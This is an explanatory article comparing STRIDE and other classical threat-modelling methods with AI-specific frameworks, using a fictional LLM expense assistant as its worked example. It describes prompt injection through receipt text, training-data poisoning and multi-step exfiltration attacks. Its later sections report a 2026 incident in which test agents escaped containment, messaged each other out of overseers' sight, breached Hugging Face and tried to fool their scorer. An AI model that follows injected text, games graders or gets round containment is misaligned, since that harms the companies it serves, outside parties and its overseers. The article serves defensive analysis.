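# Threat modelling for AI systems: AI-specific frameworks and mnemonics compared with classical security methods

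## What is threat modelling, and how do the classical methods work?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what can go wrong in a system, done before someone exploits it. Software teams usually do it while the design is still easy to change, by drawing the system and using a method to find threats to its parts. The best-known method, STRIDE, dates from an internal Microsoft memo of 1999. Attack trees appeared in print the same year, and PASTA and LINDDUN came later. All four are older than today's AI products. Since about 2020, security specialists have been publishing methods specific to AI systems, such as the PHANTOM-B mnemonic and the layered MAESTRO framework. Whether these newer methods add anything depends on which threats the older ones already find.

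ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, describes threat modelling as examining one's own systems "with the mindset of a hacker". *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) criticises this kind of advice. Adam Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat modelling process at the time, found that "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers. To show security experts how that instruction felt, he asked them to think like a professional chef. The classical methods are largely attempts to give ordinary engineers a procedure they can follow without having to imagine how an attacker thinks.

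### The four questions

Shostack later reduced the procedure to four questions, whose wording he revised between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains his choices.

Answering "What are we working on?" should give the team a shared picture of the system. Adam Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" implies the team must analyse the whole product, including parts nobody plans to change. The picture is often a data flow diagram, though a state machine or a message sequence chart also works.

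STRIDE and related methods help answer the question "What can go wrong?" Shostack deliberately leaves the word "threat" out of that question because professionals can argue at length over what counts as one.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. Sometimes it makes sense to drop a feature. Shostack's example is a signup process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must still protect. Repairs go into the team's ordinary backlog so that threat modelling is not blamed for their cost.

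The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed them as bugs. Shostack has since widened it to include whether people would do the exercise again and whether penetration tests and incident reports reveal fewer problems over the years.

The field has the most trouble with the question of whether the team did a good job. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article that sets out the STRIDE procedure, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Two years later, Shostack still listed measurement among the open research problems. Without an established measure, it is hard to support any claim that one method is better than another.

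Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes the four questions as standard in organisations including Anthropic, Google, MITRE and the FDA. The firm sells training in threat modelling, so its claim warrants some caution. The questions are easy to apply to different technologies because none of them refers to a particular one.

### Drawing a data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows where data comes from, what handles it and where it ends up. It has four kinds of element, and threat modellers add a fifth symbol for trust:

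- An external entity (a rectangle) is a person or system outside the team's control. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* puts third-party APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software calls another's, in this group.
- A process (a circle) is running code.
- A data store (two parallel lines) is data at rest, such as a file or a database.
- A data flow (an arrow) is data moving between the other elements.
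- A trust boundary (a dotted line) separates parts that the team trusts to different degrees.

According to Shostack, Microsoft settled on this notation because engineers understand it quickly and because many attacks involve data moving through a system. He defines a trust boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. This gives engineers something definite to look for, but they still need judgement to place the boundaries, which Hernan and colleagues call perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

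The article's worked example begins with a flawed diagram for a fictional company, Fabrikam, which wants a server that collects accounting files from its salespeople's machines, analyses them and produces weekly reports. The diagram shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned readers because reading was not the problem at hand, but who reads the sales figures matters a good deal to their security. One rule is therefore that every data store needs a writer and a reader. Another is that data never passes straight from a person to a disk, because a process always writes it. The article also advises merging similar elements inside the same boundary and warns against modelling both sides of a boundary in detail at once. The improved diagram shows the salespeople's machines only as external entities. An attacker need not use Fabrikam's software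 on those machines, so modelling that software's behaviour would give false comfort.

Trust boundaries also help a team set priorities. Hernan and colleagues give more attention to a flow that crosses the internet than to one that stays inside a boundary, but they still give the internal flow some attention because a database might later move to another machine. This is a compromise between the strict theoretical view that internal flows can be ignored, since the team trusts everything inside the boundary, and the practical view that anything can fail. Teams need some way to divide their time, since a typical Microsoft diagram in 2008 had between 10 and 150 elements, by Shostack's count.

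### STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team use six headings to look for threats during design: spoofing of user identity, tampering with data, repudiability, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The initials spell STRIDE. The memo also distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is a possible undesirable event, such as a stranger reading a sensitive file. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, such as bad permissions on the file. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit the flaw.

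In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the memo revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats. His own paper with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, from about the same time, only gave the conclusions of experts who had thought hard about smart cards.

Hernan and colleagues match the memo's six threats to security properties, which the memo itself does not do. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) adds short definitions. The last column below lists the diagram elements to check for each threat under Microsoft's method.

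| Threat | Property it violates | What happens | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone or something passes for another | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes data or code without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies an action and no evidence can settle the matter | External entities, processes, logs |
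| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Data reaches someone with no right to see it | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Legitimate users lose the service or get a worse one | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains abilities that nobody granted | Processes |

Some of the categories have broadened since 1999. Spoofing in the memo mostly concerns user identity, whereas Shostack's chart includes pretending to be a website or a Windows system file. Repudiation differs from the other categories because, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) points out, the person who repudiates does nothing to the system and only denies having done something earlier. One of the textbook's authors assembled the acronym for the original memo.

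Microsoft's earlier practice was to have people brainstorm threats. Shostack reports that even with experts present, the results raised doubts about completeness and repeatability. The remedy was "STRIDE per element", in which the team takes each element of the diagram in turn and considers only the threats that tend to affect that kind of element. For Fabrikam's flow of sales files, the team checks whether someone could alter the files on their way over the internet (tampering), read them (information disclosure), or keep salespeople from reaching the server (denial of service). Denial of service on the last day of a quarter might have a material effect on the company. The team writes down each threat and chooses a defence. Hernan and colleagues advise against dwelling on whether deleting a salesperson from a list is tampering or denial of service, since either label puts the threat on record.

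The article then finds an attack that its own analysis had missed. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same valid sales data twice. Nobody in the example had thought of this under "tampering". The article finds it only by using a set of ready-made questions about how data flows can be tampered with, one of which concerns protection against replayed messages. Analysts can use the six STRIDE categories to decide where to look, but they need knowledge of the particular technology to recognise what is there. Without that knowledge, they can fill in every cell of the table and still miss the replay.

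The table's origins also limit it. Shostack says its pairing of threats with elements comes from an unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases that reached Microsoft's security response centre. It reflects the flaws for which Microsoft issued updates. He does not claim that it applies universally, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace the list. Under "Beyond the basic threats", the memo sets aside several problems that software alone cannot fully solve, including harm from parties with legitimate access, such as a rogue administrator or a trusted vendor whose program sends user data back to the vendor without asking. The University of Wisconsin–Madison textbook adds that no letter covers physical injury, such as harm from a faulty medical device, and half-seriously proposes STRIDED, with a final D for "damage" or "danger".

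Hernan and colleagues say that in nearly every case where their teams used STRIDE, they found a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), an employee's account of about nine months spent mostly with customers, reports insecure design issues in every engagement. In both, the method's developers describe their own work without a comparison group. The accounts make it believable that examining a design systematically finds flaws, but they cannot show that STRIDE finds more than another systematic method would. A completed analysis also does not prove a system safe. Hernan and colleagues note that threats frequently appear only when someone joins separately sound components into a larger system.

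### Attack trees, PASTA and LINDDUN

An attack tree reverses STRIDE's order of work by starting with the attacker's goal. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts that goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. These are OR branches, where any one suffices. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND branch, because the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the numbers. If each leaf has a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, so the root gives the cost of the cheapest attack. In Schneier's illustration, that cost is $20,000 for a thief without special equipment, who would bribe someone who knows the combination. If that person is paid enough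 to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost at the root rises only to $60,000, because threatening someone is then cheaper than bribery. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of every branch and estimate every number. A textbook chapter, also titled *Attack Trees* (2014), presents trees both as an alternative to STRIDE and as a way to organise threats found by other methods.

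PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a much larger undertaking that considers business risk at the start and the end. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) describes seven stages. The team (1) defines its business, security and compliance objectives, (2) sets the technical scope, (3) breaks the application down into components, users and permissions, (4) analyses threats, (5) looks for vulnerabilities in the actual code, (6) links threats to vulnerabilities with attack trees, and (7) estimates the risk to the business and decides how to mitigate it. The fourth stage relies heavily on threat intelligence and lists of known attacks, which keeps attention on things that have really happened. But the textbook warns that these lists will not contain threats arising from a system's own unusual design, so the team has to add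 those itself. *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*, from VerSprite, the firm of PASTA's co-creator, presents the process more as a framework for combining other methods than as a closed method. GitLab's *Threat Modeling* reports that the software company evaluated several popular frameworks and based its own approach on PASTA, with a few minor changes.

LINDDUN, developed by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, applies the element-by-element idea to privacy. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists its seven threat types as linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Linking means connecting two pieces of data about a person without necessarily knowing who the person is. Detecting means working out that a record exists without being able to read it. The analyst checks each element of a data flow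 diagram against these types, using threat trees that set out common causes. LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a threat, whereas STRIDE treats it as a property to protect. A log that proves who did what helps security but can harm a person who has good reason to want deniability, so a team that uses both methods will sometimes get opposite advice about the same data store. NIST, the US standards agency, includes *LINDDUN privacy threat modeling framework* (2020) in its list of privacy resources, but the entry came from the Leuven group itself, so it is better evidence that the framework is available than that NIST endorses it.

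Security practitioners also often refer to two other frameworks. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes an intrusion as seven steps an attacker must complete to reach an objective. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues techniques that real intruders have used, grouped by the intruder's goal.

### An example system: the expense assistant

A large language model, or LLM, produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. It learns to do this from training data, a very large body of text. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model misbehaves. Developers often add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the LLM's input. They may also connect the LLM to tools, which are functions such as sending mail, running code or making a payment. An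 LLM that can act through tools is an agent. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, whether the attacker types it directly or hides it in material that the LLM reads.

Suppose a company runs an expense assistant. An employee uploads a receipt. The company's application finds the relevant passages of the expense policy and sends them, with the receipt and some standing instructions, to an LLM on a provider's servers. The LLM compares the receipt with the policy and replies with either a refusal or a request to pay. The application passes a payment request to a payment tool, which holds the credentials for the company's bank account.

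| Element | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | External entity | Uploads receipts and receives decisions |
| Finance staff | External entity | Write the expense policy and read the log |
| Bank | External entity | Carries out payment orders |
| Provider's training pipeline | External entity | Collects training data and produces the LLM |
| Expense application | Process | Receives claims, retrieves policy passages, calls the LLM and the payment tool |
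| Hosted LLM | Process | Reads the receipt and policy, then refuses or requests payment |
| Payment tool | Process | Orders payments with the company's bank credentials |
| Claims store | Data store | Holds receipts and the status of each claim |
| Policy documents | Data store | Hold the company's expense rules |
| Log | Data store | Records claims, LLM replies and payments |

Four trust boundaries divide the system. The staff boundary lies between people's devices and the company's servers. The provider boundary lies between the company's servers and the provider's. The payment boundary surrounds the payment tool, the only part of the application that can move money. The bank boundary separates the company from its bank. Microsoft's training page *Visualize risk* lists each flow with the two elements it joins and the boundary it crosses, and the same layout suits the expense assistant.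 A request and its reply count as one flow.

| Data flow | What it carries | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Employee ↔ expense application | Receipt and claim; decision | Staff |
| Finance staff ↔ expense application | Policy documents; log reports | Staff |
| Expense application ↔ claims store | Receipts and claim status | None |
| Expense application ↔ policy documents | New rules; relevant passages | None |
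| Expense application ↔ log | Claims, LLM replies and payments | None |
| Expense application ↔ hosted LLM | Instructions, receipt and policy passages; refusal or payment request | Provider |
| Expense application ↔ payment tool | Payee, amount and claim number; result | Payment |
| Payment tool ↔ bank | Payment order; confirmation | Bank |
| Provider's training pipeline → hosted LLM | The trained model and its later versions | None (both on the provider's side) |

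With Microsoft's pairing of threats and elements, even this small system needs 63 checks: 8 for the external entities, 18 for the processes, 10 for the data stores (the log has an extra one for repudiation) and 27 for the data flows.

The diagram draws the hosted LLM as a process, which is debatable. ISACA's example of a bank's AI fraud-detection system also has a trust boundary at a third-party cloud provider, but that doesn't settle how to draw what lies beyond it. Microsoft defines a third-party API as an external entity, and a hosted LLM is a third-party API. Drawing it that way would reduce the total from 63 checks to 59, removing the checks for tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege against the component that reads whatever someone has written on a receipt.

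## Which AI threats does STRIDE already find, and what does it leave out?

An analyst can apply STRIDE to the expense assistant without changing it. If the analyst draws the hosted LLM as a process, they will find at least one serious threat for each of the six letters.

| STRIDE threat | Element | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Employee | Someone with a stolen password files claims as a colleague |
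| Tampering | Hosted LLM | Someone plants documents in the provider's training data, and the resulting LLM approves any receipt from a certain hotel |
| Repudiation | Log | An employee denies causing a payment, and the log holds the LLM's reply but not the exact text that led to it |
| Information disclosure | Hosted LLM | Text on a receipt makes the LLM repeat its standing instructions, including the amount below which nobody checks a claim |
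| Denial of service | Hosted LLM | Thousands of long uploads on the last day of the month use up the company's quota with the provider |
| Elevation of privilege | Hosted LLM | Text on a receipt tells the LLM to pay an outside account, and the LLM requests the payment |

Poisoning fits under tampering. The security company Sophos classifies it that way in an article applying STRIDE to AI systems. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a version of the method for generative AI, extends tampering from changes in code to contamination of training data. But poisoning is easy to miss in the diagram of the expense assistant, because the provider's training pipeline appears as an external entity, which is checked only for spoofing and repudiation. The flow from the pipeline to the LLM is checked for tampering, but the model is poisoned before it enters that flow and isn't altered in transit. The analyst finds poisoning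 only through the tampering check on the LLM itself, and only by treating a change to the training data as a change to the LLM.

A leaked prompt is a simpler case, in which someone reads the confidential standing instructions without permission. Sophos counts this as information disclosure, along with model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy.

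The misused payment right takes more thought because no component exceeds its permissions. The LLM is allowed to request payments, and the payment tool is allowed to make them. The employee is the one who gains privileges, because someone who is only allowed to file claims has moved the company's money. An analyst who looks for software that breaks its own access rules will miss the threat, but is more likely to find it by considering what each person could get the software to do.

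Prompt injection causes both the disclosure and the unauthorised payment in the table. Sophos lists it under spoofing and tampering as well. Under the rule that Hernan and colleagues applied to Fabrikam, the label hardly matters as long as the threat is recorded. Recording the threat is harder, because an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection could work through all six STRIDE categories without thinking of it, just as the Fabrikam analysis missed the replayed sales data.

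So when critics say that STRIDE misses a threat, they may mean that no category fits it, which leaves even a well-informed analyst nowhere to record it. Fixing that requires a change to the method. Or they may mean that a category fits, but doesn't prompt analysts to think of the threat unless they already know about it. In that case, a list of known AI attacks to read alongside STRIDE may be enough.

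### Instructions hidden in data

Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE's creators built it for deterministic software, and that natural-language input breaks traditional threat modelling. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. An LLM has no equivalent protection because it receives the company's instructions and any submitted text, such as an employee's receipt, as one sequence of tokens, any of which can affect what it does next. Prompt injection exploits the LLM's ability to respond to natural language, which is also what makes it useful, so the magazine thinks a complete fix is unlikely.

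However, confusion between code and data is much older than LLMs. Sophos compares neural networks with the memory overflows described in a well-known 1996 hacking article, which also let attackers run data as if it were a program. STRIDE has no letter for memory overflows or SQL injection either. Analysts can record these attacks and prompt injection by their effects, but they have no letter to remind them to look for them.

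In the expense assistant's diagram, a single flow carries the standing instructions, the policy passages and the receipt to the LLM. Drawing three separate arrows would show that one carries text from outside the company. But the LLM still combines the three inputs, and drawing a trust boundary inside it would be wrong because nothing enforces one there. It is safer to assume that the LLM's reply deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text it has read. An analyst who assumes this will treat every payment request from the LLM as if the employee had written it, and will ask what the payment tool should do with it.

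### Agents with several roles

STRIDE per element depends on knowing each element's type. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that an AI agent has no fixed type, because it is a process that also stores data, carries data and acts on its own. One part of a system may treat the agent as a trusted internal component while another has to treat it as a possibly hostile external one.

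Bishop Fox threat-models an example agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employee profiles in an internal database. The firm applies all six STRIDE categories and concludes that replacing the agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. Once the agent can also reach airline systems and approval workflows, the firm switches to MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI system into layers, and then combines it with STRIDE. In the combined model, one threat is that the agent could grant itself an approval because it has permission to write to the approval database. The firm notes that STRIDE also covers this threat, as data tampering.

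Analysts already check a process for all six STRIDE threats, which weakens the objection, at least as far as the categories go. Treating the LLM as a data store as well would only repeat the checks for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Treating it as an external entity as well would only repeat those for spoofing and repudiation. The analyst loses checks only by treating the LLM solely as an external entity.

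Several roles change what a check means. Tampering suggests altered code when the target is a process and altered records when it is a data store. For an agent that remembers earlier conversations, altered records may be the greater danger. In another of Bishop Fox's scenarios, someone inserts text into a vendor file, and the agent then treats that vendor as the company's preferred supplier. An analyst can deal with this by adding one symbol to the diagram, to show the agent's memory as a separate data store, but has to know that it is needed.

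### Defences that sometimes fail

Many defences against prompt injection are AI models that inspect an LLM's inputs or outputs, and they miss some attacks. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that a persistent attacker may need only one success. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 malicious receipts and each attempt is independent, someone who submits 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams can offer only statistical assurances about AI.

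Unreliable filters are a serious problem, but they belong to a later stage of threat modelling than STRIDE. STRIDE helps a team answer "What can go wrong?", while unreliable filters make it harder to answer "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?" Adding a category to STRIDE would not make a filter more reliable. A team that has bought a filter may still wrongly mark prompt injection as fixed, when the filter has only made the attack less likely.

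A defence need not depend on an AI model's judgement. Doshi and colleagues propose checking each tool call with separate software that the agent cannot bypass. The software would block some sequences of calls, require others, allow harmless ones and ask the user about the rest. It would also track labels on data, so that an agent could not put private information into an email to someone outside the meeting. They tested this on a mathematical model of a calendar agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found private data leaking into an email when there were no rules, but found no leak once the rules were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This result applies only to the mathematical model, as the team had yet to build the component that would enforce the rules. The guarantee also holds only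 if the labels on the data are correct.

The expense assistant could have similar limits. The payment tool could refuse any payee except the employee's registered bank account, any amount above a fixed ceiling and any second payment for the same claim. These rules would apply whatever the LLM writes. They would stop the payment to an outside account in the table above, but not the approval of a forged dinner receipt for a believable amount. The company would still depend on the LLM or a person to catch the forgery.

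### Attacks in several steps

Christian Schneider, who reviews the security of AI assistants, describes in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) how an analyst can check every component of such a system and still miss the attack. He imagines a company assistant that reads email. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval software filters documents, only authorised people can change the LLM's instructions, and the tools check permissions. Each component seems acceptable on its own. Yet an attack like EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim, can pass through all of them in turn. The attacker's text enters as ordinary input, influences retrieval, changes the assistant's plan and ends with data leaving the company.

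Schneider says that an analyst who applies STRIDE to the whole path will see the problem. The fault therefore lies in applying it one element at a time, since the final harm is ordinary information disclosure. He also argues that STRIDE has no category for hostile text that stays in an agent's memory and affects later decisions. That claim is less convincing, because planting text in a memory store is tampering with a data store. He relies on his own reviews and does not say how often the conventional approach failed.

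His remedy combines scenarios with classical attack trees. For the expense assistant, the root of the tree might be "the company pays an outsider". One branch requires all of the following:

- The attacker gets text into the LLM's input.
- The LLM follows that text and requests a payment.
- The payment tool accepts an unregistered payee.
- Nobody stops the payment before the bank carries it out.

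Since this is an AND branch, blocking any one step stops the attack. The tree makes the payment tool an obvious place for a strict rule, whereas the LLM can't be relied on to refuse every time. PASTA's sixth stage also uses attack trees. Multi-step attacks are therefore a good reason to use other methods alongside STRIDE per element, but they don't justify discarding the classical methods as a group.

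### The Cloud Security Alliance's claims

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has the most detailed list of supposed gaps in STRIDE. Ken Huang uses the list to introduce his own framework, MAESTRO, so he has an interest in finding gaps. Only some of the gaps he lists fall outside STRIDE's existing categories.

| Claimed gap | Existing category | What the analyst lacks |
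|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering (STRIDE) | A reminder, and a diagram that includes training data |
| Inputs crafted to fool a model | Tampering (STRIDE) | A reminder |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure (STRIDE) | A reminder |
| Compromised models and software libraries | Spoofing and tampering (STRIDE) | A reminder to ask where each model came from |
| Finding out whether a person's data was in the training set | Detecting (LINDDUN) | A reminder |
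| Actions that nobody can explain or audit | Repudiation (STRIDE), in part | A log that records reasons as well as actions |
| Agents that collude or compete harmfully | None, unless an attacker directs them | A category |
| Unpredictable actions and misaligned goals | None, unless they cause a disclosure, an outage or the like | A category |

Huang writes that STRIDE "lacks the necessary scope" for data poisoning, but he also says it finds data tampering in AI agents, and poisoning is data tampering. His example of a misaligned goal, a trading agent that someone has corrupted so that it maximises losses, is also tampering. Only an agent that went wrong without anyone corrupting it would clearly need a new category.

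PASTA already draws on lists of known attacks, so its analysis will include attacks on AI if those lists do. This weakens Huang's objection that PASTA gives no detailed guidance on AI attacks and needs extensions to handle poisoning or manipulated goals. PASTA's greater disadvantage, which Huang also mentions, is the time and labour it takes.

As Huang says, LINDDUN omits denial of service, poisoning and model extraction. It is a privacy method, and its developers never offered it as a complete account of security. Its "detecting" category already covers membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, so Huang's proposal to extend LINDDUN to cover this attack would mostly add an example.

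Other publications make the same case in more general terms. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, states that STRIDE and PASTA do not cover an agent's reasoning. *ASTRIDE* (2025) calls existing methods poorly equipped for agents and introduces its own extension. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), a proposed security design for groups of agents, is more informative. It adapts STRIDE's categories but still needs an extra row for "emergent threats" such as collusion and unexpected group behaviour, and that row lists no defence within the protocol. The claims in Huang's list that hold up best also concern harm that agents cause without an attacker planning it.

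### Harm without an attacker

Doshi and colleagues give an example of harm without an attacker. A user tells a calendar agent about an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleagues involved. Bishop Fox's travel agent could similarly book a flight to the wrong San Jose, or read a date in the American order when the employee meant the European one.

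STRIDE can cover some of this. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat doesn't require a malicious intruder. The calendar email therefore counts as information disclosure, because private data reached people with no right to see it. Similarly, an agent that accidentally overloads a database causes a denial of service.

STRIDE has no category for a fabricated answer. Suppose the expense assistant rejects a valid train fare by citing a rule that isn't in the policy. The LLM had permission to read the claim and write a reply, and no one altered the policy, impersonated anyone or gained any rights. If the false rule counted as "tampering", so would every software error.

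Security and quality control are hard to separate when an agent has access to money, although it is fair to argue that STRIDE, as a security method, need not find wrong decisions. The company suffers the same loss whether the LLM pays the wrong account because of a hostile receipt or because it misread a number, and the same limit on the payment tool would prevent both. If separate teams handle the two cases, each may assume that the other has asked for the limit.

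### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions "that no human directed". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet, but they left messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages and eventually used flaws in that service to get online. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later.

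Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

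The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI names attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answer but had inferred that the scorer would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. An earlier report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The August reports make that hard to believe of every agent, because some stated in their recorded reasoning that the activity was outside their task or unauthorised. Some of those agents carried on, and others declined to take part.

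The independent investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and they say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

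For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion from outside, and STRIDE fits it well even though the intruder was software. The agents used other people's exposed credentials (spoofing), obtained private data (information disclosure) and gained administrative control (elevation of privilege).

OpenAI had anticipated unauthorised outbound traffic, which its technical report lists among the risks that its controls were meant to address. Many test environments also used the same credentials for the package service, and anyone checking that service for repudiation threats would have asked how to tell one agent's actions from another's. OpenAI concludes that basic measures such as isolation and least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, remain as vital as ever. It adds that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately.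 Schneider criticises element-by-element analysis for the same reason.

STRIDE does not cover why the agents began the attack. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions. It also found that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. A team with good enough containment could keep an agent contained without understanding these causes, but they suggest further fixes. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. It also found that its usual product instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

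### Asset, component or insider?

Threat models usually treat assets, system components and threat actors as separate categories, but an AI model can belong to all three.

An analyst who treats the model as an asset will consider whether someone could steal or copy it. OpenAI locked away the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the system behind most of the attack. Theft matters less to the company that runs the expense assistant, because the provider owns the LLM and has to protect it. STRIDE per element treats the model as a component, specifically a process that someone could trick, overload or alter. Neither view would lead an analyst to consider what the model might do with its legitimate access if nobody interfered with it.

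Bishop Fox reports that some organisations begin their threat models by assuming that their own AI agents are insider threats. The Hugging Face incident supports this precaution, since the agents started from access that OpenAI had given them. Using STRIDE this way means reconsidering rogue administrators and other insiders, which the 1999 memo set aside.

Comparing an AI agent to a human insider risks attributing human motives to the model, which Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* warns against. The firm's PHANTOM-B mnemonic counts humanising models as a threat in its own right. Press reports described an agent leaving notes for "future versions of itself", but the firm suggests that the notes could simply have been reminders to make up for the model's limited working memory. OpenAI's later account partly supports this explanation. The notes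 often began as external memory, then became a means of communication when other agents found them. In a shorter post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though many tried to deceive the automatic scorer.

A useful definition of "insider" would therefore cover anything with legitimate access that may use it in ways its owner did not intend, whatever the motive. Employers deter dishonest staff with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, but such threats have little effect on software that can run as hundreds of copies at once. Limits on access work better for software. For the expense assistant, the analyst would imagine the worst payment request the LLM could produce and work out how far it would get. That depends on the payment tool and the bank, not on whether the request came from a forger, a misread number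 or the LLM's training.

### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous machinery have long studied accidents that nobody intended. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the work of Nancy Leveson. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, explains that STPA treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. The analyst (1) decides which losses to prevent and which system states could lead to them, (2) diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive, (3) looks for commands that could be unsafe, (4) works out why a controller might give them, and (5) writes requirements to prevent those commands. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or LLM agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using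 STPA* (2025).

For the expense assistant, one loss is money paid out against company policy, and another is an employee left without a refund. The command to examine is the payment request. It is unsafe if the LLM issues it for a forbidden claim, issues it twice or fails to issue it for a valid claim. Possible causes include hidden instructions in a receipt, a rule the LLM invents, last year's policy supplied by the retrieval software, and finance staff who read the log only once a month, after the money has gone. The analysis therefore covers both attacks and honest mistakes, including the invented rule, which had no place in STRIDE. A hazard list from the Systems Engineering Research Center, SERC (2025), mixes causes in the same way for an LLM with retrieval. It includes malicious users, unacceptable answers to harmless requests and people who rely on the system too much or too little.

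A data flow diagram represents feedback worse than any other part of this analysis. It shows a log and an arrow to the finance staff, but not whether they read the log in time or have the authority to stop anything. Both mattered at OpenAI. In late May, a team there saw an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were communicating this way, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

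Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had identified a similar weakness a month before the attack. They applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, built from real companies' public documents. They found plenty of detail in those documents about monitoring and access controls. They also found that someone was named who could expand an agent's use, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it, and they found no statement of who could pause a system. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. The study shows that the method directs attention to a kind of failure that STRIDE's categories do not describe. It doesn't count as a successful prediction, because Carlucci and colleagues made no claim about any particular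 company and acknowledged that companies might have unpublished internal rules.

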